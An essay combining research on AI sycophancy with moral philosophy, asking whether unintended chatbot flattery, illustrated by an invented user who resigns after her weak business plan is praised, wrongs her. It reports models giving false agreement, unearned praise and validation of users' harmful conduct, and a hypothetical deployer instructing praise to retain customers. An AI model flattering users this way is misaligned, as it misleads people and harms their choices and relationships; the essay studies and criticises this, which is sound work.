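# Whether AI flattery that nobody intended can wrong the user

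## How a model comes to flatter when nobody meant it to

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its users more than the facts, or the model's own best answer, support. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to generate their replies. Researchers have found sycophancy in assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. Such flattery may harm a user. It is harder to say whether anyone has also wronged her by failing to give her something she was owed, because usually nobody decided that the model should flatter.

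In an invented case, Mara writes a weak plan for a business of her own. She pastes it into a chatbot, mentions that she wrote it and is thinking of leaving her job, and asks for an opinion. The chatbot calls the plan excellent, and Mara resigns. Two organisations shaped that reply: the developer, which trained the model and decided to release it, and the deployer, which put the model into the product Mara uses and wrote its standing instructions. (One company can be both.) Nobody at either has heard of Mara or wanted the model to call weak plans excellent.

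### What counts as sycophancy

The word "flattery" covers several behaviours that can occur separately. One is false agreement, where the model endorses a wrong claim because the user has made it. This is the easiest to test because there is a right answer to check against. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) put factual questions to five assistants and then objected to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

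A model can give unearned praise even when the user has made no false claim for it to agree with. It can also correct someone's arithmetic and still call her brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excess praise as the praise in the reply minus the praise that the contribution warrants, given its quality and what one would expect of that person. "Great work" suits a child who has added two numbers but sounds odd when said to an engineer who has done the same. By this measure, 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excess praise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 1.3% of replies on economics questions with fixed answers, but in 41.9% on moral reasoning, where quality is a matter of judgement. The researchers did not test business plans, though these are surely closer to moral essays than to exam questions. Identifying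 excess praise also takes judgement. Two veteran schoolteachers who were asked to do it agreed with each other only moderately (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Models can also validate the user's conduct, approving of what she has done or is about to do. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that a person tries to keep up in company, and defines social sycophancy as preserving a user's face to excess. Its test, ELEPHANT, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged against the poster, eight models on average still took the poster's side in 42% of cases. GPT-4o, for example, commended the good intentions of someone who had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins.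 The top comment on Reddit is a rough standard of right and wrong, and the forum may have judged some of those posters too harshly. But in a comparison that didn't rely on verdicts, the models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to open requests for advice, while human advisers did so in 60%. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) instead measures social sycophancy with a psychometric scale whose items come partly from dictionary definitions of the word "sycophancy".

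The reply to Mara is unearned praise. It would also be false agreement if it endorsed her sales forecast, and validation if it applauded the idea of resigning.

A reply can be warm without being sycophantic. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference, a picture of herself), the reply moves towards that cue, and the movement reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. They have piloted the rule on only 48 examples, but it fits this case well enough. Mara gave a cue when she said she wrote the plan, and the reply moved towards it by calling the plan "excellent" and left out the list of holes in it. Under this rule, a friendly reply that included the list would not have been sycophantic, and neither would the same praise for a good plan.

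### From raters' choices to a flattering model

A developer shapes a model's manner mostly through training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to instructions. Preference training comes next, and most explanations of sycophancy start with this stage. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

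The developer has the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score. Training adjusts these scores until they predict which answer raters pick. The developer then tunes the original model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

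Suppose now that raters often see a flattering answer beside a candid one that is otherwise just as good, and that they pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The usual formula for turning choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If g is the reward of the flattering answer minus the reward of the candid one, then

probability that raters prefer the flattering answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Setting the left side to 0.6 and solving gives g = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, a small gap, as one would expect from a mild preference.

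Tuning enlarges the raters' six-to-four preference for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that the model that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/w), where r is the answer's reward and w is the weight of the penalty. The odds of flattery against candour therefore grow by a factor of e^(g/w), where g is the difference in reward between the two. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that factor is e^4.05, or about 58. If the model flattered in 10% of such cases before tuning, the odds were 1 to 9. After tuning, they are about 6.4 to 1, which means the model flatters in roughly 87% of cases.

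This is a fairly severe idealisation. It allows only two sorts of answer, each with a single reward, and assumes that the 60% holds for every prompt, that the reward model has copied the raters' habits exactly, and that the tuning has reached its optimum. Shapira and colleagues idealise the reward model and the tuning in the same way and warn that real training falls short on both. The result also depends heavily on the penalty. At a weight of 1, the odds grow by only half, so 10% becomes 14%. Despite these caveats, strong tuning can still turn a slight lean among raters into a settled habit of the model, even if no rater wanted it.

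The 60% guess can be checked against *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which graded three public collections of human choices for how far each answer sided with the user. Leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between models. The figure was about 52.5% in Community Alignment, which gathers annotators from five countries. At that rate, the calculation above would raise 10% only to 23%. Ties were the most common outcome in all three sets. Counting each tie as an even split lowers the 59% to 54% or 55%, and the tuned rate to between 38% and 48%.

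The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right, and agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. But a model trained on such data might still learn more broadly that agreement is rewarded. Where the user's moral claim was mistaken, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the preference depends a good deal on whom a developer asks and what it asks them to judge.

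### Where the habit comes from

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, provided the early evidence on preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had picked. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked. In one of their experiments, which resembles Mara's situation, assistants gave the same text more positive feedback when the user said she had written or liked it.

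Reward models' preference for flattery seems to come from the raters' choices, not from an error in learning them. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) favoured agreeable answers at close to the human rate, although they favoured jargon and vagueness at rates far from people's.

Tuning with that copy has different effects on different prompts. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a mistaken answer, generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On some 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the top-scoring reply from a batch made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Although the reward models did not favour flattery on most prompts, a model that had gone through full RLHF was still more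 sycophantic overall than its predecessor. Sharma and colleagues also found that stronger optimisation raised some forms of sycophancy and lowered others, and that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of sycophancy on three families of open models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The amount of data may explain part of this, because fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the examples in both stages were about equally sycophantic.

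Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different sycophantic habits appear at different stages of training. After pretraining alone, models already shift their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and they shift further when the claim comes from a professor than when it comes from someone who admits to being wrong almost every time. They presumably learned this from human writing, in which people defer to professors. The habit of dropping a correct answer merely because the user objects was largely absent after pretraining but present in every model that had gone through the later stages.

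So the explanation that raters like flattery and the model learned to supply it is at best partly true, and it is hard to say how much of the flattery it accounts for. The open models in these studies are small, and as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of their fine-tuning data came from large commercial models that had already been through preference training. The raters' preferences may have reached the small models through that data. The makers of the commercial models do not publish their training methods in enough detail for outsiders to check. Mara's chatbot would probably run on one of those commercial models.

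Flattery can also come from two sources that involve no human raters. The first is grading by a language model according to written criteria, which developers now often use in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders whose criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than an otherwise identical model trained on criteria that played those values down. They had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble; values drawn at random raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The second source, which had a larger effect, is information about the user supplied after training. Across 14 models, putting a profile that matched the user directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Whether a product stores such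 profiles and feeds them to the model can be the deployer's decision.

### What "unintended" means

The word "sycophant" is an awkward fit for unintended flattery. In ancient Athens it meant someone who brought false accusations for personal gain, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that it presupposes an agent with a motive. They prefer "agreeableness bias" when a study has not asked how people perceive the replies. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) keep the word but distinguish human sycophants, who flatter on purpose to get something, from models, whose sycophancy emerges from their training data, objectives and designers' choices. When applied to a model, "sycophancy" therefore describes a pattern in the output and implies no motive.

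Unintended flattery is sycophantic output that nobody at the developer or the deployer aimed to produce, either as an end or as a means. A deployer that tells its chatbot to praise every plan so that customers keep paying intends the flattery, even though its goal is money. So does a developer that discovers the flattery and keeps it because it retains users. In Mara's case, the people behind the chatbot aimed for answers that raters would approve of, and the flattery was an unintended side effect.

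Flattery that is unintended in this sense can still result from people's choices. People chose approval as the training objective, recruited the raters, selected the fine-tuning examples and set the penalty weight. The flattery can also be foreseen. The researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human judgements could yield answers that please the judges but are flawed. Anthropic staff published measurements of such flattery two years later, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after public complaints about its flattery. A developer that releases a model in 2026 therefore has good reason to expect it to flatter some people, though the developer may not know how often or in which conversations. Yang and colleagues observe that developers tend to gain from the extra use that sycophantic models attract, while the risks fall mostly on users. Gaining from flattery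 is different from aiming at it, but it does give a company a reason not to examine the problem closely.

Several people contributed to the reply Mara received, and each did something unremarkable. A rater slightly preferred the kinder answer, an engineer chose a penalty weight, and somebody approved the release. It isn't obvious that any of them owed Mara candour, or that the company did as a separate party. If wronging someone requires intending to, they don't seem to have wronged her, unless foresight is close enough to intention to count. If carelessness is enough, we have to say how much care a stranger with a business plan could demand, and from whom. The word "excellent" came from a model, and whether a model can owe anyone anything is far from settled. Mara may simply have had bad luck with a faulty product, or she may have suffered a wrong that nobody committed, if that is possible.

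## Harming someone, acting wrongly and wronging someone

Suppose Mara's business fails and her old job has gone to somebody else. She is worse off, and most people would say that the chatbot's praise harmed her. Whether anyone acted wrongly or wronged her are separate questions, though people often don't distinguish the three in ordinary speech. To harm someone is to set back her interests, which a storm can do as well as a person. To act wrongly is to do what one morally ought not to do, whether or not one owed it to anyone in particular to act differently. To wrong someone is to fail to meet an obligation one has to that person, which gives her grounds to complain and to expect an apology or redress.

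### Harm as a setback to interests

The definition of harm comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. As Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark explain in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (2024), Feinberg holds that a person has an interest in anything whose condition makes her better or worse off. Examples include health, a sharp mind, tolerable surroundings, a degree of freedom and, in Mara's case, her savings. An event harms a person if it leaves her worse off in one of these interests than she would have been without it. Feinberg distinguishes harms from mere hurts and offences, which are unpleasant but impede no interest. If the chatbot had listed the flaws in Mara's plan, she might have felt hurt for an evening without being harmed.

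The account has known difficulties. People can have a stake in almost anything, including things others find unreasonable, and they can fail to notice a setback that everyone else sees. The account also has trouble with cases where one harm prevents a greater one. If Mara's employer was about to dismiss her on worse terms, then resigning left her no worse off than she would have been, even though she lost her job by resigning. The comparison also needs a baseline. Mara's position after the flattery looks different when compared with her position after a candid reply than with her position after no reply, and the experimental evidence has the same problem.

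### What flattery does to people's judgement

Some of that evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The team overlaps with the one behind ELEPHANT, the earlier test built on Reddit posts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approve of what a user has done or proposes to do. Four models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The score is the share of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action, among those that explicitly take a side.

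On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human respondents affirmed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average (49% in the abstract). The article labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so this is probably a gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If it is a ratio, they would be at about 58%. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate there is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. The models also affirmed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto paperwork.

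Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect the people who read them. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for all three. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit. In each dilemma, the forum had found the poster at fault and GPT-4o had approved. Participants read either an approving reply or one that shared the forum's view. One of these experiments also varied the style of the reply, from warm to machine-like. The other told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

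Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt "in the right" and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after a sycophantic reply minus the average after a non-sycophantic one, with the relative change in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
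| Imagined dilemma, style varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects are smallest in the most realistic setting, though even there they are very unlikely to be due to chance. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model somewhat more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A warm tone made no significant difference to the shift in judgement. Participants who thought their adviser was objective shifted their judgement further.

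Cheng and colleagues report that their Reddit result also holds when checked against other human judges. All the participants in the experiments were in the United States. There was no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval, so the differences in the table might reflect an effect of approval, an opposite effect of disapproval, or both. That matters less for someone like Mara if the proper comparison for her is with a candid reply. In the live chats, no outsider had judged the conflict, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been correct. Apart from the letters, the experiments recorded the intentions people stated straight after reading, not what they later did.

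On Feinberg's account, this is decent evidence of harm. Someone who has behaved badly and now won't apologise may lose a friendship in which she has a stake, and she may not trace the loss to the chatbot, whose answer she liked. The friend, who never used the chatbot and gets no apology, may also be harmed. The evidence applies less directly to Mara, since none of the experiments concerned money or careers.

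### Why harm does not settle the matter

The effects on participants, however large, could not by themselves show that anyone had wronged them. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement about as much either way. The harm did not depend on who they thought was speaking, whereas wronging does depend on who is speaking. A close friend who tells you that you were right to walk out, while privately thinking otherwise, may have let you down. A stranger on a forum who honestly misjudges your story probably hasn't, and a horoscope that happens to encourage you can't have.

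A randomised experiment isolates the effects of a reply. It does not measure what the writer had promised, what the reader had agreed to or what either could have known. The researchers arranged for some participants to read flattery, but volunteers who agreed to take part on fair terms have little to complain of, even if the flattery affects them exactly as much as it affects a paying customer. Showing that flattery wronged a reader requires the further premise that somebody owed that reader something better, which a larger sample cannot establish.

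Diberardino and colleagues argue that writing on algorithms regularly fails to separate harming someone from wronging them. They find that most articles on "algorithmic harm" never define harm, and that some cite Feinberg's definition but then describe harms as wrongful setbacks, merging the two ideas he separated. An earthquake harms people without wronging them, although a builder who put up shoddy walls may have wronged the people inside. If a firm's software picks an employee for redundancy on justified grounds, the employee is harmed but not wronged. A biased hiring program that rejects a qualified applicant because of her race wrongs her, even if she is unharmed because she never wanted the job and has already taken a better one. Researchers who call everything harm overlook cases where one occurs without the other. They also understate what companies may have to do, because a harm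 does not by itself oblige anyone to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues end by calling for accountability frameworks that recognise sycophancy as a distinct category of harm. A government can reasonably act on harm alone, as it does when it builds flood defences. But holding someone accountable to the user also requires a premise about what they owed her.

Diberardino and colleagues discuss a hospital algorithm that used the cost of past care to estimate how ill people were, and so gave Black patients less extra help than they needed. They hold that it also wronged the white patients, who gained from it, because those patients were part of an unjust system. This is hard to accept. A white patient can condemn the system, but it is much less clear what the hospital would owe him an apology for. We can avoid the difficulty by accepting that conduct may be wrong without wronging everyone it affects.

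### One party or two

In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Michael Thompson treats the difference between doing wrong and wronging someone as a difference in the form of the judgement. He calls "X did wrong" monadic because it describes one party, and "X wronged Y" bipolar because it relates two. Judgements about duties to someone and rights against someone are also bipolar. If X wronged Y by doing something, then X had a duty to Y not to do it, and Y had a right against X that X not do it.

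An act can be wrong and involve another person without wronging that person. If a stranger pries into your private affairs and you lie to him, Thompson thinks that you may have acted wrongly, because honesty requires more of you than justice does. But you have not wronged the stranger, who had no business asking. Thompson calls him "the occasion, not the victim" of the lapse. By contrast, a man who breaks a promise does wrong someone, but only the person to whom he made it, even though everyone who relies on the practice of promising can object.

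Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, looks for the practical difference between duties owed to someone and other duties in what happens after a breach. Only the person who was owed the duty can accept the apology and forgive, and she is the proper person to receive redress. The difference can't be that only she may demand performance, since bystanders may demand it too, and sometimes should when a victim is timid or unaware. Someone who fells a redwood for fun has arguably breached a duty, but there may be nobody he could ask for forgiveness.

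*Does it matter whether we do wrong?* (2015) takes the more radical view that morality can do without the monadic notion and attend only to who has wronged whom. That would make the redwood hard to explain. It would also obscure a possibility that matters for flattery. A company that releases a model it knows to be sycophantic might act wrongly because it degrades the advice available to the public, as a factory degrades a river. Mara and journalists could rightly condemn the company, but it would not follow that it had wronged Mara in particular, or that she was better placed than the journalists to forgive it.

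### Infringing a right and violating it

For Mara to have been wronged, it is usually said, she must have had a right. But people sometimes have good reason to act against a right, so Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. If you have a right that I not do something and I do it, I *infringe* your right. If I also act impermissibly, I *violate* it. On her account, infringing your right wrongs you only when it also violates that right.

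Johann Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, thinks we should assess an act from two separate perspectives. The agent-centric perspective concerns how well or badly the agent behaved, including whether the act was permissible. The patient-centric perspective concerns how the act affected other people, in particular whether it wronged any of them and how seriously. A patient here is anyone on the receiving end of an act.

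He argues from two cases. In the first, which he adapts from Feinberg, a sudden storm traps you in the mountains. You break into an empty cabin and burn the owner's furniture for three days to stay alive. You have infringed the owner's property rights, and your duty to pay for the furniture shows that he still had them. But you acted permissibly, and begging his forgiveness would be inappropriate. Thomson and Frick agree that you did not wrong him.

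In the second, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you stop it by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most philosophers who are not consequentialists would say that you acted impermissibly and wronged him, and again the two accounts agree. The accounts disagree if enough people are on the track. Unless you think killing an innocent person is forbidden whatever the stakes, pushing the man becomes permissible at some number, and Thomson's account implies that you then no longer wrong him. Frick finds this very hard to believe, since it would mean that you had no cause to ask his family's forgiveness.

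Frick proposes that to wrong someone is to cause her a moral injury that impairs your relationship with her. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, he means the basic relationship of goodwill that holds between all moral agents, including strangers. The person you wrong may resent you and stop wishing you well. You have reason to seek her forgiveness as well as to compensate her for the damage.

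According to Frick, you wrong someone if she had a right that you not do what you did and she could permissibly and rationally have refused to let you do it. The owner of the cabin could not decently have left you to freeze, so you did nothing that he was entitled to forbid. The man on the bridge could permissibly refuse to die for others, however many they were. The word "rationally" covers smaller cases, such as kicking a colleague under the table to stop her falling asleep in front of her boss. You infringe her right not to be kicked, but it would be foolish of her to refuse the favour.

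Someone who sides with Thomson might reply that a permissible push leaves horror, regret and a heavy obligation to the family, but that none of this amounts to a wrong. The proposal may also be circular. If the relationship is impaired because the victim has grounds for resentment, and she has those grounds because you wronged her, the impairment explains little. The test of whether she could have refused avoids this problem because one can apply it without first deciding who wronged whom, so it is the more useful part of the proposal.

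Mara clearly meets the second half of the test, because nobody has a duty to put up with false praise of their own business plan, and she had good reason to refuse it. Whether the flattery wronged her therefore depends on whether she had a right to something better, and what that might be needs a separate argument.

The dispute with Thomson also bears on companies. A developer might argue that releasing its model was permissible, flattery included, because the model helps millions of people. On Thomson's account, if that argument succeeds and covers what happened to Mara, nobody has violated her rights, so nobody has wronged her by infringing them. On Frick's account, it still matters whether she could have declined to bear that harm for everyone else's benefit. He thinks people must accept small sacrifices for large enough goods, such as losing a little finger to save five lives. A few unearned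 compliments might well fall within that limit, but it is much less obvious that people must accept losing their livelihood so that others can have a pleasant assistant.

### Wronged without a right

Neither side of that dispute questions the link between wronging someone and infringing her right. The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell rejects that link in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025), where he argues that people can be wronged even when nobody has violated any right of theirs. According to Sandy Steel's 2025 review of the book on the legal site Jotwell, Cornell identifies rights by several features. The holder of a right can waive it, demand that others respect it and have it enforced. The right also gives other people a special kind of reason to act, and it has a characteristic feel. Cornell looks for cases in which these features are missing but resentment and apology still seem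 apt.

One such case is an overheard lie. Your colleague dislikes a customer, so he falsely tells them that the South Bridge has reopened, and you overhear. That evening you have an asthma attack, head for the hospital by that bridge and find it closed. Your colleague could not have foreseen that you would rely on his words, so you played no part in his thinking about what to say. Cornell concludes that he violated no right of yours, but he still owes you an apology.

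Steel replies that everyone may have a right not to suffer serious distress from someone's lie, whether or not the distress was foreseeable. He adds that if the colleague had been careless about the bridge rather than dishonest, it is less clear that you have any grievance. Unintended flattery looks more like the careless version, and whether carelessness can wrong someone is a separate dispute. Mara's claim is stronger than that of the person who overhears in one respect, because the chatbot addressed its answer to her and the companies behind it could easily foresee that somebody would ask such a question and act on the reply.

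Cornell's other example is closer to a faulty product. A roofer promises that your new roof will last twenty years, and it fails the next winter. He promised that something would be so, which is different from promising to do something. Cornell therefore doubts that you had a right to any particular action from him, but still thinks he wronged you and owes you more than a new roof. Steel suspects that we are imagining bad workmanship. In Steel's version, the roofer did everything to the highest standard, you never believed the roof would last twenty years, and it failed after ten because of an undetectable flaw in one timber. Regret then seems fitting, but blame does not. Steel's version is persuasive, and it suggests that a sincere assurance followed by a bad result isn't a wrong unless the person who gave the assurance was also at fault in some way.

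Most philosophers still accept the link with rights, or something near it. Bowen (2025) notes a middle position, on which you can wrong someone by breaching a duty you owed her even if she had no corresponding right. If Cornell is correct, even that position is too narrow, since the person who overheard the lie was owed nothing in advance. Someone could then have wronged Mara even if she had no right to a candid review.

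### Four versions of Mara's case

What anyone owed Mara is unsettled, so the combinations of harm and wrong are easiest to see in versions of her story where that is clearer.

In one variant of the case, a deployer sells the chatbot as a frank reviewer of business plans but secretly instructs it to praise every plan so that customers renew. Mara pays, believes what she reads, resigns and loses her savings. The loss harms her, and the deployer also wrongs her, because it took her money for candour and deliberately gave her something else. In the original story she suffers the same loss, but the deployer made no such promise and gave no such instruction, so her complaint has to rest on some other duty and, probably, on carelessness.

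Harm can also come without a wrong. Suppose Mara knows that chatbots praise nearly everything and doesn't trust the word "excellent", but resigns on a hunch that it happens to be true this time. The plan is still weak, and she still loses her savings. Cornell has argued, in a 2021 paper summarised on PhilPeople, that someone who gambles on another person's conduct has no standing to complain of the resulting losses, whereas someone who relies on it may. If that holds for chatbots and the companies behind them, Mara gambled and has no standing to complain. Harm without a wrong is even clearer if the plan is good, the chatbot praises it fairly, and a flood ruins the shop in its first month.

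In another version, she is neither harmed nor wronged. An accountant has already shown her the plan's flaws, and she has decided to keep her job for now. One gloomy evening, she asks the chatbot to pretend the plan is brilliant, just to cheer her up. It praises the plan lavishly, and she goes to bed happier. Even if she normally has a claim to candour, she has waived it here.

The remaining case is a wrong without harm. As in the original case, the chatbot calls the weak plan excellent and Mara resigns. Then her only competitor retires, a new office block across the road brings her customers, and within a year she earns more than before. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, the flattery left her better off financially. But if somebody owed her a candid answer, her later good luck doesn't change the fact that she didn't get one.

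Frick's treatment of luck helps show how much this matters. Two drivers set out equally drunk, each with a 2% chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, and Ursula runs over a child. They are equally at fault, but Ursula has gravely wronged the child, while Lara has at most wronged the people she endangered, which is far less serious. On this view, Mara suffers a smaller wrong if she is lucky than if she goes bankrupt, even though whoever failed her behaved identically in both cases. The parallel is imperfect because a person's right against being run over is infringed only when the car hits her, whereas a claim to a candid answer goes unmet as soon as the answer comes, before luck can make a difference.

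Frick's test does not excuse the flatterer, even though the flattery turned out to be for Mara's good. The colleague who was kicked had no rational ground to refuse the kick, because it was for her own good, and the kicker could foresee that benefit. When Mara asked her question, nothing she or anyone else knew suggested that false praise would benefit her, so it would have been rational for her to refuse it.

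A follower of Feinberg could instead say that the lucky Mara was harmed. Feinberg thought that few wrongs are wholly harmless, and Mara surely had some interest in knowing what she was risking when she gave up her salary. This is plausible, but if every claim automatically counts as an interest, then harmless wrongs are impossible by definition, and the applicant whom a biased program rejected for a job she didn't want must have been harmed too. It seems better to say that Mara gained overall and can still object to how it happened. She may want an apology, though she has no loss to be compensated for.

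## Whether wronging someone requires intent

People often defend themselves by saying "I didn't mean to", and everyone at Mara's developer and deployer could truthfully say the same. If lack of intent is a complete defence, unintended flattery may harm users but cannot wrong them, regardless of what anyone owed them. This defence is easier to test on a person than on a company.

Suppose Mara asks Daniel, a former colleague who runs a shop, to read her business plan before she decides whether to quit her job. He calls it excellent, and she resigns and loses her savings. Daniel's conduct could fit any of five descriptions. He intended to wrong her if he bore a grudge and hoped the plan would ruin her. He intended the false praise but not the wrong if he saw the plan's flaws and praised it anyway to avoid an awkward evening. He was reckless if he praised the plan without reading the figures,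 knowing she might resign on his word. He was negligent if he skimmed the figures while watching football and missed an error any shopkeeper would have caught, never realising he might have missed something. He was faultless if he read everything carefully and the plan failed because of an undetectable misprint in the council's table of rents.

Tannenbaum (2018), in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, distinguishes recklessness from negligence by what the person would have done with the risk in mind. A negligent driver who texts at the wheel would have put the phone down if she had thought about the danger, while a reckless driver has thought about it and keeps texting.

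Mara hears the same word and loses the same money in all five versions. None of the people behind the chatbot meant it to flatter her, so only the last three conditions could describe them.

### The argument for intent

The best argument that intent is necessary is that wronging someone means expressing ill will or disregard towards her, and that only intentional conduct does so.

Support for the claim about ill will comes largely from the British philosopher Peter Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) observes that if someone accidentally treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt or malice, but I won't resent it in the same way. He concludes that resentment responds to the attitude behind an injury. We demand some degree of goodwill or regard from the people we deal with, and we resent its absence. We can resent deliberate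 rudeness, for example, even though it may do no damage apart from the attitude it displays.

Strawson's account of forgiveness strengthens the argument. He thinks that asking for forgiveness involves admitting that one's action displayed an attitude the other person could properly resent, and repudiating that attitude. If someone hurts another person without displaying such an attitude, there is nothing to repudiate or forgive. Since the need for apology and forgiveness is much of what distinguishes wronging from harming, one might conclude that wronging someone requires a bad attitude.

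Ordinary excuses seem to fit this picture. "He hadn't realised" and "He was pushed" leave the injury as bad as it was, but they show that it was consistent with goodwill. (Strawson treats "He's only a child" as a different sort of plea, one that questions whether the person is a fit target of resentment at all, and a language model would raise that question before any other.)

The claim that only intentional conduct expresses an attitude also has some appeal, because people's intentions are usually good evidence of how they regard us. If Daniel misses an error by accident, Mara seems to learn something about his concentration but nothing about what he thinks of her.

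### Carelessness and forgetting

Strawson's own examples show that this last thought is mistaken. He lists indifference alongside malevolence among the attitudes people mind, and a man who treads on my hand without caring that I exist need not be aiming for it. People tend to show indifference through what they don't bother to do.

In one of Tannenbaum's examples, a spouse finds birthdays and anniversaries unimportant. The rest of the family have made it clear that these days matter to them, but the spouse makes no effort to remember and forgets again. In another, a tenant hears a scream outside but doesn't look because he doesn't want to miss a game on television. A woman is being stabbed to death, and she would have survived if he had called for help. Neither the spouse nor the tenant meant any harm or knew what was at stake, but they didn't know because they cared too little about other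 people compared with their own concerns. Daniel's inattention during the football may well be evidence of what he thinks of Mara after all.

Some later accounts state Strawson's demand in more practical terms, as a demand that people give our interests their proper weight when they decide what to do. Lewinsohn (2024) sets out this idea in *'I didn't know it was you'* in order to criticise it. Warm feelings do not satisfy the demand, and a considerate friend can fail it once, when tired, without any change of character. A person can also fail it without intending to, simply by not thinking of someone's interests.

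A defender of intent could answer that each of these failures began with a deliberate choice. The driver chose to pick up her phone, and the spouse chose not to write down the date. That is true, but neither chose to hurt or slight anyone. If any earlier choice is enough, the intent requirement excludes very little, because somebody also chose to approve the release of Mara's chatbot.

A more plausible view is that wronging someone requires disregard, deliberate or not. That would cover the reckless Daniel and probably the negligent one. But Tannenbaum also describes a nurse who sincerely wants to help his patients but is overconfident about his memory. He doesn't write down a doctor's instructions, misremembers the dose, and causes a patient to have a seizure. She argues that he is to blame for the injury even though his will was good, because the fault lies in how he sees himself. People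 can be devoted to others and still be conceited about their own abilities, though sometimes a nurse who cared enough would have distrusted his memory. Tannenbaum discusses only individuals. An engineer who cares about users but trusts her own tests for flattery too much would be in much the same position as the nurse.

### Promises broken without fault

A person can break a promise without ill will or carelessness. *In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker, 2017) asks why I wrong Stephanie, and not her friend Talya, if I promise to help Stephanie move house and then don't. Jonker answers that promisees have an interest in being able to count on what people promise them, and that this interest justifies the duty. This explanation doesn't depend on my attitude to Stephanie.

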